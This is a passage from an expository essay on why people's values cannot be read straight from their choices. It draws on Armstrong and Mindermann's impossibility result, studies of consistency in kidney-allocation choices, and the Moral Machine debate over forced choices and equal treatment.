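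They lead to different advice. Suppose she asks a friend to decide for her in a case where pressing the button would save one life on balance. If the −1.6 is a value, pressing is worth −0.8 to her and he should not press. If it is a bias, pressing is worth +0.8 and he should press.

### Any values fit any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show how general this problem is. They were writing about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer tries to work out what people want from what they do. Their setup has three parts. A reward function R gives a number to every action in every situation, and represents what the person values. A planner p is the decision process. It takes a reward function and produces a policy π, which is a complete description of what the person does in every situation:

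p(R) = π

The observer knows π perfectly and wants to find p and R. (The policies in the proofs contain no randomness, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that their setting can imitate it.)

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner turns R into π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π from every reward function, so that p(R) = π whatever R is. Without some knowledge of how a person decides, even a complete record of their behaviour is therefore consistent with every possible set of values.

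Values can also be turned upside down. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward function the way p would treat its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

In the button example, the reversed respondent wants more people to die, thinks killing is better than letting die, and usually picks whichever option she thinks is worse, so she gives exactly the same answers as before.

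Armstrong and Mindermann describe three more pairs of planner and reward function that fit any policy at all. They call these pairs degenerate:

1. The reward is 0 for everything, and the planner always produces π. The person values nothing and merely behaves as she does.
2. The reward is 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. She wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake.
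3. The reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the lowest. She always does the worst thing by her own standards.

Someone who tries to help her but is wrong about her values can do a lot of damage. Regret is the gap, by her true values, between the best available result and the one she gets. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and others, which shows that whatever policy the helper follows, his regret is at least half the largest possible regret for some reward function. Suppose he has to choose between two actions, each worth between −1 and 1. His regret is largest, at 2, when he picks an action worth −1 and the other was worth 1. Tossing a coin lowers his expected regret in that case to 1, and no strategy guarantees him less. He can't rule out large regret by being cautious, because he has no evidence against any reward function, though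 the theorem doesn't imply that the worst-case reward function is likely.

### Ambiguities that more choices remove

Amin and Singh, whom Armstrong and Mindermann cite, distinguish two less serious gaps of this kind. The first is that the score's zero and scale are arbitrary. The second comes from watching someone in too few kinds of situation, and an observer can remove it by watching her choose optimally in enough others.

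The answers of the perfectly consistent respondent described earlier are compatible with youth being worth anything between nothing and one life. A new kind of question, in which she chooses between rescuing one young person for certain and a chance of rescuing two old people, would narrow this range. If she has no preference when the chance is 75%, the young person is worth 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 old lives, so youth is worth half a life.

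That calculation assumes that she handles probabilities correctly. If she reacts to a 75% chance as though it were 60%, the young person is worth only 1.2 old lives, and youth is worth a fifth of a life. Armstrong and Mindermann add this kind of ambiguity to the other two. It arises whenever people may decide imperfectly, and observing them in more situations may not remove it, because they may make the same errors there.

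### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simpler of two theories that fit equally well, as scientists usually do, isn't enough to infer a person's values from her behaviour. This holds even though an account in which a woman hates everything she does sounds needlessly strange. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the theory.

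If a planner and reward function fit the person's behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function produces her policy. A program for the pair therefore needs only a small addition to become a program for the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The degenerate pairs can be made by adding a line or two to that shortest program, such as "the reward is 1 for whatever the policy does", so they are about as short as any pair that fits. Reversing a pair adds only two minus signs, and "choose the highest score" is no shorter than "choose the lowest".

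The length of a program depends on the programming language, so some of these claims are weaker than others. One could design a language in which the sensible account of a person is the single character 0 and every other account is pages long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which short programs can carry out the steps just described, though how short those programs must be is a matter of intuition.

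| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any values are compatible with any behaviour | Theorem |
| Reversing both values and decision process leaves behaviour unchanged | Follows from the definition |
| Some reward function gives the helper at least half the largest possible regret | Theorem, from earlier work |
| The degenerate accounts are among the simplest that fit | Semi-formal: proved given a "reasonable" language |
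| The reversed account is about as simple as the original | Semi-formal: proved given a "reasonable" language |
| The account that people would find sensible is more complex than the degenerate ones | Conjecture |

The arguments for the conjecture are informal. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's mistakes would have to include a great many facts like that. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Slovic and Tversky found that participants disagreed about which choices were rational in the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one account of a person's mistakes therefore adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

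This is plausible, but the case against simplicity doesn't depend on it. Even if the sensible account were very short, its mirror image would be very short too. In the button example, neither reading of the −1.6 is simpler, since both use the same two numbers.

People who favour the simplest account have proposed other measures of simplicity. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the account in which the person values nothing. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate accounts. But one could then use the first account for half of all situations and the second for the rest, dividing the complexity between planner and reward function in whatever proportion the rule requires.

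### Assuming what a mistake looks like

People still judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions", or premises about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They describe this as a case of Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is.

The logit model already makes such an assumption by treating people's errors as random, which is known in inverse reinforcement learning as noisy rationality. If someone's errors consistently lean in one direction, the fit includes them in the weights. A reluctance to act can therefore appear as a weight of −1.6 in a list of moral considerations.

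We can rule out the absurd accounts by assuming only that people choose what they think better more often than what they think worse. Suppose the questions are divided equally among cases where pressing the button saves a net one, two, three, four or five lives. If the −1.6 is a value, the respondent picks the better option 78% of the time, leaving out ties. If we reverse that account, she picks it 22% of the time, which violates the assumption. If the −1.6 is a bias, she picks the better option 65% of the time, which is consistent with it.

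So people who fit ethical weights needn't worry that a respondent secretly wants everyone dead. The theorem matters because the assumption that rules out this possibility doesn't settle the question of doing and allowing. We could strengthen the assumption by preferring the account in which the respondent makes the fewest mistakes. That would favour reading the −1.6 as a value, but it would also favour the second degenerate account, in which nobody ever makes a mistake.

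A more promising reply is to assume that people have only certain biases. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work by Evans and others that infers people's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. The researcher could add questions in which pressing the button harms no one. Suppose the respondent's reluctance to press is 0.6 points in those cases and 1.6 in the original ones. If her inertia is the same in both, it accounts for 0.6 points, and the remaining 1.0 is the moral difference she sees between killing and letting die.

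This is a good experiment, and the extra questions rule out the possibility that the whole 1.6 is constant inertia. But the division into 0.6 and 1.0 depends on the assumption that inertia stays the same. A critic can say that people find it harder to act when someone will get hurt, so the bias is 0.6 in the harmless cases and 1.6 in the others, and the moral difference is zero. Both versions fit all the answers. The assumption would be uncontroversial for some other biases, such as a tendency to pick whichever option is on the left of the screen. Nobody will defend that tendency as a moral principle, and a researcher can cancel it out by swapping the sides at random. Many philosophers, however, defend the principle that killing is worse than letting die.

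### Letting people correct themselves

Economists face the same difficulty when people's choices are inconsistent, and they haven't settled on a solution. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, a paper on welfare economics, describes the existing approaches as a hodgepodge. They include proposals for classifying certain choices as mistakes, methods based entirely on respect for people's choices, and questions about happiness.

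One way to avoid imposing a view is to ask the person which of her choices were mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked participants which general rules, or axioms, they wanted their decisions to satisfy, and gave them a financial reason to answer sincerely. Participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider choices that broke a rule they had endorsed. Many wanted to follow the standard axioms and revised their choices to fit. Nielsen and Rehbeck explain that this helps to distinguish people who break a rule by mistake from people who break it because they don't accept it.

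The button respondent could do the same. The researcher might show her that she lets two people die rather than kill one, and ask whether she stands by that. The weight looks like a bias if she says she should have pressed, and like a value if she says it would be wrong to kill someone even to save two.

This is probably the best of the replies, because it relies on her own standards. It still needs the premise that her second answer has more authority than her first. She may revise because she has thought harder, because she wants to seem consistent, or because she supposes that the researcher wouldn't have asked if her first answer had been right. Her revisions are behaviour too, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them as much as to her original choices. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.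 A rule about lotteries is easier to endorse in advance than a general rule about killing. Someone may accept "always minimise deaths" when she hears it, then consider the button case and decide that the rule was the mistake.

### Mistakes that show up in bets

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, are more optimistic about inferring mistakes from choices. They propose starting with an assumption about preferences so mild that hardly anyone would reject it, and using it to infer people's beliefs from their bets. They would then compare those beliefs with the true probabilities. If the two differ, they would look for a general theory of the mistake and use it to interpret other choices.

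Suppose a fair coin has come up heads six times in a row. A woman can bet on tails, which gives her a 45% chance of a dollar if the next flip is tails, or on heads, which gives her a 55% chance of a dollar if it is heads. She bets on tails. After six tails, she bets on heads, even though heads now has the 45% chance and tails the 55%. If she likes money and doesn't care how coins land, she must believe that the side that hasn't come up is due, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy.

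Now she can choose to get blueberries if the coin lands tails and huckleberries if it lands heads, or the reverse. After six heads she wants the blueberries on tails, after six tails she wants them on heads, and with no earlier flips she doesn't mind. An observer who knows about her mistake can tell that she prefers blueberries, because she always attaches them to the side she expects. If the observer instead assumes that she makes no mistakes, he has to conclude that she has a peculiar taste for matching fruit to coin flips, and he learns nothing about which fruit she likes.

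With one modest assumption about money, we can separate a preference from an error using choices alone. Kőszegi and Rabin accept that behaviour can't confirm the assumption, but argue that ordinary economics depends on similar ones, even when it treats people as perfectly rational. Their *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007) describes a person who always shares when she can. She may be glad of the opportunity, or she may share only to avoid guilt and be happier if nobody gave her the option. Her choices are the same either way. The Chicago fundraisers' flyer gave people a chance to avoid the request, but someone who would feel guilty about hiding from a collector would open the door anyway.

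The method works for coins because a coin has a true probability to compare with the woman's belief. Researchers have no such benchmark for how much worse killing is than letting die. They can use bets to find out whether the button respondent doubts that the button works, and correct her weights for that. But the −1.6 may remain even when all her factual beliefs are accurate, and researchers would then have no benchmark to compare it with in the second step.

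People's predictions about themselves offer another benchmark, but Kőszegi and Rabin describe a difficulty with using them. A pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetic, and would choose that now if she could. When the time comes, she asks for the anaesthetic. Her prediction was wrong, and there are two natural explanations. She may have been unable to imagine the pain, in which case her later choice is the better guide to her welfare. Or she may have wanted a natural birth all along but lacked the self-control to go through with it, in which case her earlier choice is the better guide. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest looking for other predictions on which the two theories differ, as economists do with any pair of theories.

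The button could produce the same pattern. Suppose the respondent bets that she will press it in a real emergency, and then doesn't. Perhaps she realised in the moment how serious it is to kill someone, or perhaps she lost her nerve. A researcher who is certain that she made a mistake still doesn't know whether to trust her forecast or her behaviour.

### Doing without the distinction

Someone who only wants to predict more answers of the same kind can ignore all of this, because the −1.6 predicts them equally well whatever its source. But a good fit doesn't help the friend who has to decide for the button respondent. Nor can a model fitted only to her split-second answers predict what she will do in new conditions, such as when she can instruct a machine a week in advance and never has to press anything. The −1.6 may then disappear if it was a failure of nerve, but it should stay if it was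 a conviction about killing. Even if the researcher tests this and the −1.6 disappears, he still needs a reason to think that her calm instructions express her values better than her quick reactions do.

Another possibility is to look at how people reach a decision as well as what they decide. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want to win, and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he must have the better hand. These aims are opposites, but either could explain her call. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code and see whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above 50% or below it. Even then we would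 have to be sure that the variable labelled as her chance of winning really is one. With a human brain, most of the problem is working out what the internal states represent.

### How people choose between kidney patients

The closest we can get to observing how people decide is to ask them to explain their decisions as they make them. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. Each participant compared three pairs of patients, who could differ in the years of life they would gain, number of dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, time on the waiting list and serious crimes.

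Half of the participants used thresholds or treated a feature in some other nonlinear way. Three considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Several counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Seven ignored features on which the two patients were close. In hard cases, eight decided by one prominent feature and four awarded points to each patient.

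Fitting a linear model to rules like these gives the wrong weights. Suppose someone gives a patient 1 point for having any dependents, however many, and that patients with none, one and two are equally common. The best-fitting straight line adds 0.5 points for each dependent, although under the person's rule the first adds 1 point and the second adds nothing.

The interviews also partly support linear models. When Keswani and colleagues offered five descriptions of how people might decide, many participants chose giving features weights and adding them up, although they could say only which weights were larger. All of this evidence is self-reported, and people can be wrong about how they decide.

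The reasons participants gave matter more than the form of their rules. One participant ignored the difference between one dependent and two because "the suffering is enormous in both situations". That is a moral view, so a rule that captures it reflects something she values. Another, choosing between a patient with a dependent and one who would live longer, explained that "in a spot of indecisiveness, I went with the amount of years". This participant seems to have used the rule to settle a choice they were unsure about. Both participants left out information about the patients, and a model that reproduced both rules perfectly would still not show which of them was a value.

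It is less clear how much these shortcuts harm predictions. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* tested this with simulated people, some of whom followed if-then rules or let the weight of one feature depend on another. A linear model fitted to their choices became less accurate as the number of such dependencies grew. When the mismatch between the model and the way people decided was large, using earlier answers to choose the next question worked no better than choosing questions at random.

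The loss is hard to find with real people. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage model in which a person first simplifies each feature, for example by turning the number of dependents into yes or no, and then combines the results. They fitted it separately to each participant in two earlier kidney studies, with 15 and 40 participants, and to five simulated decision-makers who followed rules like those from the interviews. The table gives the average share of held-back choices each model predicted correctly.

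| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Two-stage | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The two-stage model does better on the simulated decision-makers, who certainly used such rules. On real participants the two are practically level.

For one participant, the two models described the decisions differently but predicted them almost equally well. In both models, dependents and alcohol mattered most to this person and past crimes hardly mattered. In the two-stage model, but not the logit model, the first dependent counted for much more than the second, and years of life gained counted only if the patient had no dependents. The two-stage model predicted 78% of the choices and the logit model 76%, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated tests. Cousins and colleagues regard their two-stage model as more faithful. They may well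 be right, but their support comes from the interviews and simulations, since the real participants' choices barely distinguish the models.

They acknowledge that their model also contains normative assumptions, such as the requirement that the order in which the patients appear makes no difference. Cousins and colleagues say that such axioms describe an "ideal" process, the one a person would prefer to follow if nothing got in the way, and they ask whether a machine should match that ideal or the process people really use. For the order of the patients, the ideal is surely better. But a researcher who built the same kind of requirement into a model of the button, so that any reluctance to press counted as a departure from the ideal, would have taken a side, before collecting any answers, on whether killing is worse than letting die.

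## What a forced choice between two options leaves out

Many of the studies described so far used forced choices, in which respondents have to pick one of two options and can't answer "neither", "equal" or "I don't know". Suppose 1,000 people are asked in this format whether a lifeboat should go to group A or group B, and 500 pick each. A logit model fitted to these answers gives the two groups equal scores. People may think the groups have equally strong claims, but an even split can also have other causes.

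### Three populations behind an even split

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three populations that would all split 50:50:

- Everyone is alike, and each person picks A on half of all occasions and B on the other half.
- Half of the people firmly favour A and half firmly favour B.
- Everyone is undecided. The question doesn't let them say so, so each person tosses a mental coin.

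If a population's answers are noisy, it makes sense to average more of them. If the population is split into two camps, averaging would only hide the conflict. People who can't decide may need more information or a better question.

To tell the populations apart, Saravanan and colleagues define three quantities for each question. An answer of A counts as +1, an answer of B as −1 and a refusal to choose as 0. A person's tendency is the average of the answers she would give if she faced the question many times and could refuse to choose.

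- Aggregate preference (μ) is the average tendency in the population.
- Persistent disagreement (τ) is the variance of people's tendencies, so it measures how far people differ from each other once their own inconsistency has averaged out.
- Non-binary mass (α) is the average probability that a person would refuse to choose.

All three populations have μ = 0. The population split into two camps has τ = 1, and the other two have τ = 0. The undecided population has α = 1, and the other two have α = 0.

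If undecided people toss fair coins, the share of forced answers that favour A is (1 + μ)/2. Forced answers therefore identify μ, but they restrict the other two quantities only to a region:

α ≤ 1 − |μ|

τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

A 70:30 split between A and B gives a μ of 0.4 but is compatible with different values of τ. If nobody is undecided, 70% firmly favour A and 30% firmly favour B, and τ is 0.84. If instead 40% favour A and 60% are undecided and choose at random, the undecided add 30 points to each side. In that case τ is 0.24, and nobody prefers B, although 30% chose it. More answers would measure the split more precisely but would not distinguish between these cases.

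### Asking twice and letting people abstain

A researcher can learn more by putting the question to the same people again, or by letting them decline to choose. In the three populations with an even split, this is what would happen:

| Population | Two people disagree | One person changes her answer | People abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alike but inconsistent | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
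| All undecided | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same question repeatedly identifies the two camps, because only their members never change their answers. Offering an option to abstain identifies the undecided. The researcher needs both methods to distinguish all three populations.

Repeats also give the size of the persistent disagreement. With A as +1 and B as −1, the chance that two forced answers disagree is half of 1 minus the average of their product. That average is μ² for two different people and μ² + τ for one person answering twice, so

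disagreement between people = (1 − μ²)/2

disagreement within a person = (1 − μ² − τ)/2

and the gap between them is τ/2. If two people disagree 50% of the time and one person contradicts herself 20% of the time, τ is 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6.

Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on artificial data, which they generated from the same assumptions as their proofs. They tried to sort questions by whether noise, persistent disagreement or indecision dominated the answers. With forced choices alone, the method did about as well as guessing. With repeats alone it confused indecision with noise, and with abstentions alone it confused persistent disagreement with noise. It reliably separated all three only when it used both repeats and abstentions.

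The model assumes that each person's tendency stays the same between the two occasions and that her second answer doesn't depend on her first. Real respondents may not satisfy these assumptions. If people remember their answers and repeat them to look consistent, the researcher will overestimate τ. If they change their minds in between, the researcher will usually underestimate it.

The fair coin is also an assumption. If everyone is undecided but 70% of the time picks the group listed first, and A is always listed first, A gets a 70:30 majority although nobody prefers it. Saravanan and colleagues chose the fair coin because it is the most favourable case for forced choices, and a biased coin makes the answers even harder to interpret.

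The quantities also need interpreting. Persistent disagreement may come from different values or from lasting differences in how people read the question. Non-binary mass combines people who think the options are tied, people who find them impossible to compare, and people who refuse to answer.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish two kinds of indecision by considering the reasons for each option separately. They call it indifference when someone has no strong reason for either option, as when she has to send a trolley into either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. They call it conflict when she has very strong reasons for both, as when she has to choose between her mother and 1,000 strangers. A logit model uses only the difference in strength between the two sides, so it predicts the same answers when the strengths are 0.45 and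 0.40 as when they are 0.05 and 0.

Flanigan and Si went back to the 20 interviews about kidney patients described earlier to look for evidence that people experience indecision. In 18 of them, they found at least one sign, such as hedging, going back and forth, or an explicit statement of difficulty. This test is generous because people also hedge when they are fairly sure. In simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their weights, but these simulated people had no difficulty recognising when they were undecided.

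### Changing answers about kidney patients

Two studies show how often people contradict themselves. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a donated kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which were repeated in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The two experiments had 52 and 19 participants who answered enough questions to analyse.

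Participants almost never changed their answers to the three easy comparisons that were repeated. On the three hard comparisons in the larger experiment, participants gave their own more common answer 86% to 88% of the time. This is less consistent than it sounds, because the figure can't fall below 50%, and someone who tossed a coin for each of 20 answers would average about 59%.

In one hard comparison, patient A would gain 10 years of life and had an elderly dependent, while patient B would gain 20 years and had no dependents. They also differed in weight, time on the waiting list and ability to work. Participants chose patient A 52.9% of the time, so two different people would disagree about 50% of the time. Participants' average consistency was 86.4%, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points, which implies that two answers from the same person would differ about 19% of the time. If the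 model's assumptions hold, persistent disagreement is therefore about 2 × (0.50 − 0.19), or 0.6.

So this nearly even split mostly reflects lasting differences between people. Two camps of equal size would produce the same figure if each member chose the patient their camp favoured 89% of the time. So would a population in which 30% always chose one patient, 30% always chose the other and 40% chose at random. The real participants were a mixture, as 15 always gave the same answer and eight gave their usual answer less than 70% of the time.

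Boerstler and colleagues say this instability makes it hard to be certain that patient A was the group's choice. The small number of participants is a bigger obstacle. With 52 people, the margin of error on 52.9% is more than 10 points either way, and asking each person more often would barely reduce it.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. A window asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. In the comparison just described, answers that departed from a participant's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, against 9.1 seconds for the others. Participants also changed their answers more often when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. A logit model predicts this pattern without any change in the weights, and Boerstler and colleagues accept that some participants may have been indifferent. Questions with similar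 scores are also the ones that reveal most about a person's weights.

Boerstler and colleagues argue that participants changed both their individual answers and how they decided. They fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger experiment, models of the same person in different sessions agreed on 79.6% of pairs. As a benchmark, they applied the same procedure to artificial answers that followed one fixed rule without error, and agreement was 88.6%. So more than half of the shortfall from 100% arises even when the decision-maker doesn't change. The rest could come from changing weights, but noisy answers would also lower agreement below the benchmark, even if the weights stayed the same.

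Models of different people agreed on 73.4% of pairs, only slightly less often than models of the same person. This small gap understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because Boerstler and colleagues fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions, but the models of the same person to one session each. Models fitted to fewer answers are less precise, which lowers the agreement between models of the same person.

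### Change or noise

Someone who answers by flipping a coin in each of four sessions is as likely to give A, A, B, B as A, B, A, B, although the first sequence looks like a change of mind and the second looks like guessing. To detect a change of mind, a researcher needs many answers that shift together.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) looked for such shifts in a larger study of kidney patients. They analysed answers from 404 people who had completed at least three of five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and again did so more often in difficult cases.

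Models fitted to separate sessions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart, with a rank correlation of −0.12. Constant noise would not produce this decline, so it is weak evidence of real change. Keswani and colleagues then divided participants by whether their answers and their fitted models were more or less stable than the median. In the most stable group, of 147 people, the models came to rely on fewer features over time. These participants may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have grown tired and started looking only at the features they cared about most. Keswani and colleagues consider both explanations and point out that a researcher would want to keep the change in the first case and ignore it in the second.

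Keswani and colleagues report large shifts in the importance of different features among the 153 people in the least stable group. Their measure adds up the squared changes from one session to the next, so noise alone would make it rise. Their prediction test gives better evidence of real change. When they trained a model on one session of a participant in this group and used it to predict later answers, its errors increased as the participant answered more questions, whereas steady noise would have kept the error rate level. The increase was clear for three of the four sessions they trained on.

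Because the repeated comparisons appeared twice in each session, a researcher could also check whether participants contradicted themselves more between sessions than within them. Someone with steady but noisy preferences would contradict themselves equally often within and between sessions, while someone whose preferences were changing would do so more between sessions. But memory could also cause more contradictions between sessions, if people recall an answer from ten minutes ago but not one from three days ago.

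Even if a person's answers clearly changed, the change wouldn't show which answer to use. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone, even those collected over time, don't reveal why people changed, and that researchers should also ask for reasons. Their study lasted only days, so a longer one might find larger changes. Its participants had no medical responsibility for the patients, so doctors might answer more consistently.

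### Equal treatment as an answer

Visitors to the Moral Machine could never say that a self-driving car should treat two groups equally. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) tested whether this mattered with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Some had to say, for example, whether self-driving cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. Others could also answer that the cars should treat men and women equally.

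When people had to choose, 87.7% preferred to save women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was available. People also favoured equal treatment regardless of age, fitness or social status.

This result conflicts with the assumption that people toss fair coins when their preferred answer is missing. If 97.9% of the people forced to choose had done so, the split between women and men would have been at most about 51:49. People who want equal treatment may still lean slightly towards saving women, or follow a familiar convention, while thinking that a car shouldn't act on either. When nothing else separates the options, even a very slight leaning is enough to decide the answer, so the 87.7% doesn't measure how strongly anyone felt.

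Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who created the Moral Machine, replied in the same issue of *Nature*. In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, they object that the word "kill" appeared in the first two answers but not in the third, and that an equally accurate third answer would be that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had already given 843 Americans a more neutral wording, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. For half of the questions, this lowered support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points. Support for equal treatment remained high for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now wanted the car to spare people who obey the law over people who break it. The wording matters, but it can't account for most of the result on gender.

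Awad and colleagues also point out that each Moral Machine dilemma varied at least two features, so a visitor who wanted the car to ignore age could have chosen based on another feature. If enough visitors had done so, age would have had no effect on the results. They concede that visitors still had no way to state a preference for equality.

Some unpublished data bear on the dispute. After the 13 dilemmas, visitors could adjust nine sliders for how much each feature should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the midpoint was the most common position for gender, fitness, the choice between passengers and pedestrians, and the choice between acting and not acting. Preferences on all four had been weak in the dilemmas. The sliders confirmed strong preferences for saving humans over animals, more people over fewer, the young over the old, and pedestrians who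 cross legally over those who don't. The sliders and dilemmas clearly differed only on social status, where visitors had tended to save high-status people in the dilemmas but then set the slider to equality.

The two studies therefore agree about gender, fitness and status but disagree about age, where about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants had chosen equal treatment. The sliders avoided the loaded wording but introduced a different bias, because each one started at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference from her 13 answers. A visitor who favoured equality often had to correct a setting that already favoured the young. Awad and colleagues found similar results among visitors who had moved the slider in question, but people who adjust a setting may still leave it too close to where it started, so it remains unclear how many people want cars to ignore age.

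### Preferences about a whole policy

If a car must hit either a man or a woman, either choice is compatible with a policy of ignoring gender. We can only tell whether the car's policy respects equal treatment by comparing its decisions across cases. Flanigan and Si call priorities like equal treatment inseparable, because what they recommend in one case depends on what happens in others. Their other examples are proportionality, the aim of giving each group a suitable share of the benefits, and egalitarianism, the aim of making sure that nobody gets too little.

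In a version of their simplest example, a lifeboat station will receive two calls this winter. Each time, two villages, North and South, will need the boat, and it can reach only one. A respondent gives a weight of 0.9 to treating the villages equally and 0.1 to helping her family, who live in North. The equality score is 1 if each village gets the boat once and 0 otherwise. The family score is the share of calls on which the boat goes to North.

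| Policy | Equality | Family | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North both times | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| North, then South | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| South, then North | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| South both times | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher asks her where the boat should go on the first call. Equality favours North by 1 point if the boat will go to South on the second call, and South by 1 point if it will go to North. She treats these two possibilities as equally likely, so they cancel out and family is the only consideration left. She says North, and gives the same answer for the second call. A model fitted to her answers puts all the weight on family, and the resulting policy sends the boat to North both times. By her own standards, that policy is worth 0.10, when another policy would have been worth 0.95.

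The researcher couldn't detect this from her answers. A higher weight on equality leaves less weight for family, which shrinks the difference between the scores and makes her answers noisier. But the scale of a logit model is arbitrary, so the researcher can't distinguish a small weight on family from a lot of noise. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out exactly in every case, comparisons of single cases are compatible with any weight on it from 0 up to, but not including, 1. This holds even if the researcher knows that the respondent has the priority.

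Priorities that cancel out only partly can mislead in a different way. Suppose another respondent wants North to get 60% of the rescues and South 40%, because more people live in North. Her score for a policy is minus the sum of the squared differences from these targets:

- North both times: −(0.4² + 0.4²) = −0.32
- one rescue each: −(0.1² + 0.1²) = −0.02
- South both times: −(0.6² + 0.6²) = −0.72

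If the other rescue goes to South, choosing North for this one improves the score by 0.70. If the other goes to North, choosing South improves it by only 0.30. On average, choosing North scores 0.20 higher, so she tends to answer North on both calls. If we fit a model that treats each call separately, we will conclude that she always wants to favour North, although she would much rather have one rescue go to each.

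Both examples assume that the respondent gives equal consideration to every way the other call might go. A real respondent who has just sent the boat to North may instead send it to South next time to be fair, much as participants in Bostyn's shock experiment switched their choice to spread the pain. Her answers then split 50:50, and a researcher could easily mistake her for someone who is indifferent or guessing.

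Alternating also breaks the assumption that a person's second answer doesn't depend on her first. If everyone alternated, people would contradict themselves every time but contradict each other only half the time, and the formula for persistent disagreement would give 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1. A variance can't be negative, so a clearly negative estimate is a sign that the model is wrong. But if only a few people alternated in a population of firm camps, the estimate would stay positive and they would go unnoticed.

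Flanigan and Si propose asking people directly for their priorities, in their own words and through structured questions, and then interpreting their choices in light of them. They call this priority-aware learning. It would help with the respondent who wants a 60:40 split, because a researcher who knew that the respondent cared about proportionality wouldn't read her answers as a preference for North.

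Flanigan and Si only outline this idea and leave the formal treatment to future work. One difficulty is turning a stated priority into a formula. "Save as many people as possible" could mean that the policy should save the larger group in as many cases as it can, or that a single failure to do so is unacceptable. The person who stated it may not know which she meant. Comparisons of single cases can't reveal the weight on a priority that cancels out exactly, so the researcher would also have to ask about whole policies.

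In the lifeboat case, the researcher can simply ask whether the boat should go to North both times or once to each village, and a respondent who cares mainly about equality will choose once each. Bigman and Gray asked this kind of question in a third study, which offered 993 Americans a choice between two self-driving cars. One considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, while the other also considered personal features such as age, gender and status. Most respondents (89.9%) chose the first car. This shows broad opposition to using the personal features as a set, but someone who objected only to judging people by status would have chosen the same car.

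With 20 calls instead of two, there are more than a million possible policies (2²⁰), too many for anyone to compare one by one. The researcher would have to summarise each policy, perhaps by the number of people it saves and the share of rescues that go to each village. A respondent could then express a preference only about differences included in the summary.

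## What one model fitted to everyone's choices measures

Researchers often fit a single model to the choices of many people, as if they all shared one set of weights. If they do, the model estimates those weights, but if they differ, the weights it produces may not describe anybody. In that case, the weights mostly reflect how often people choose each kind of option over the alternatives. An option can win most of its comparisons even if most people would rank another one first, or if another one is better for people on average.

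### The Moral Machine experiment

The largest study of this kind used the Moral Machine, the website about self-driving cars. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, and reported that over 2.3 million people had made them.

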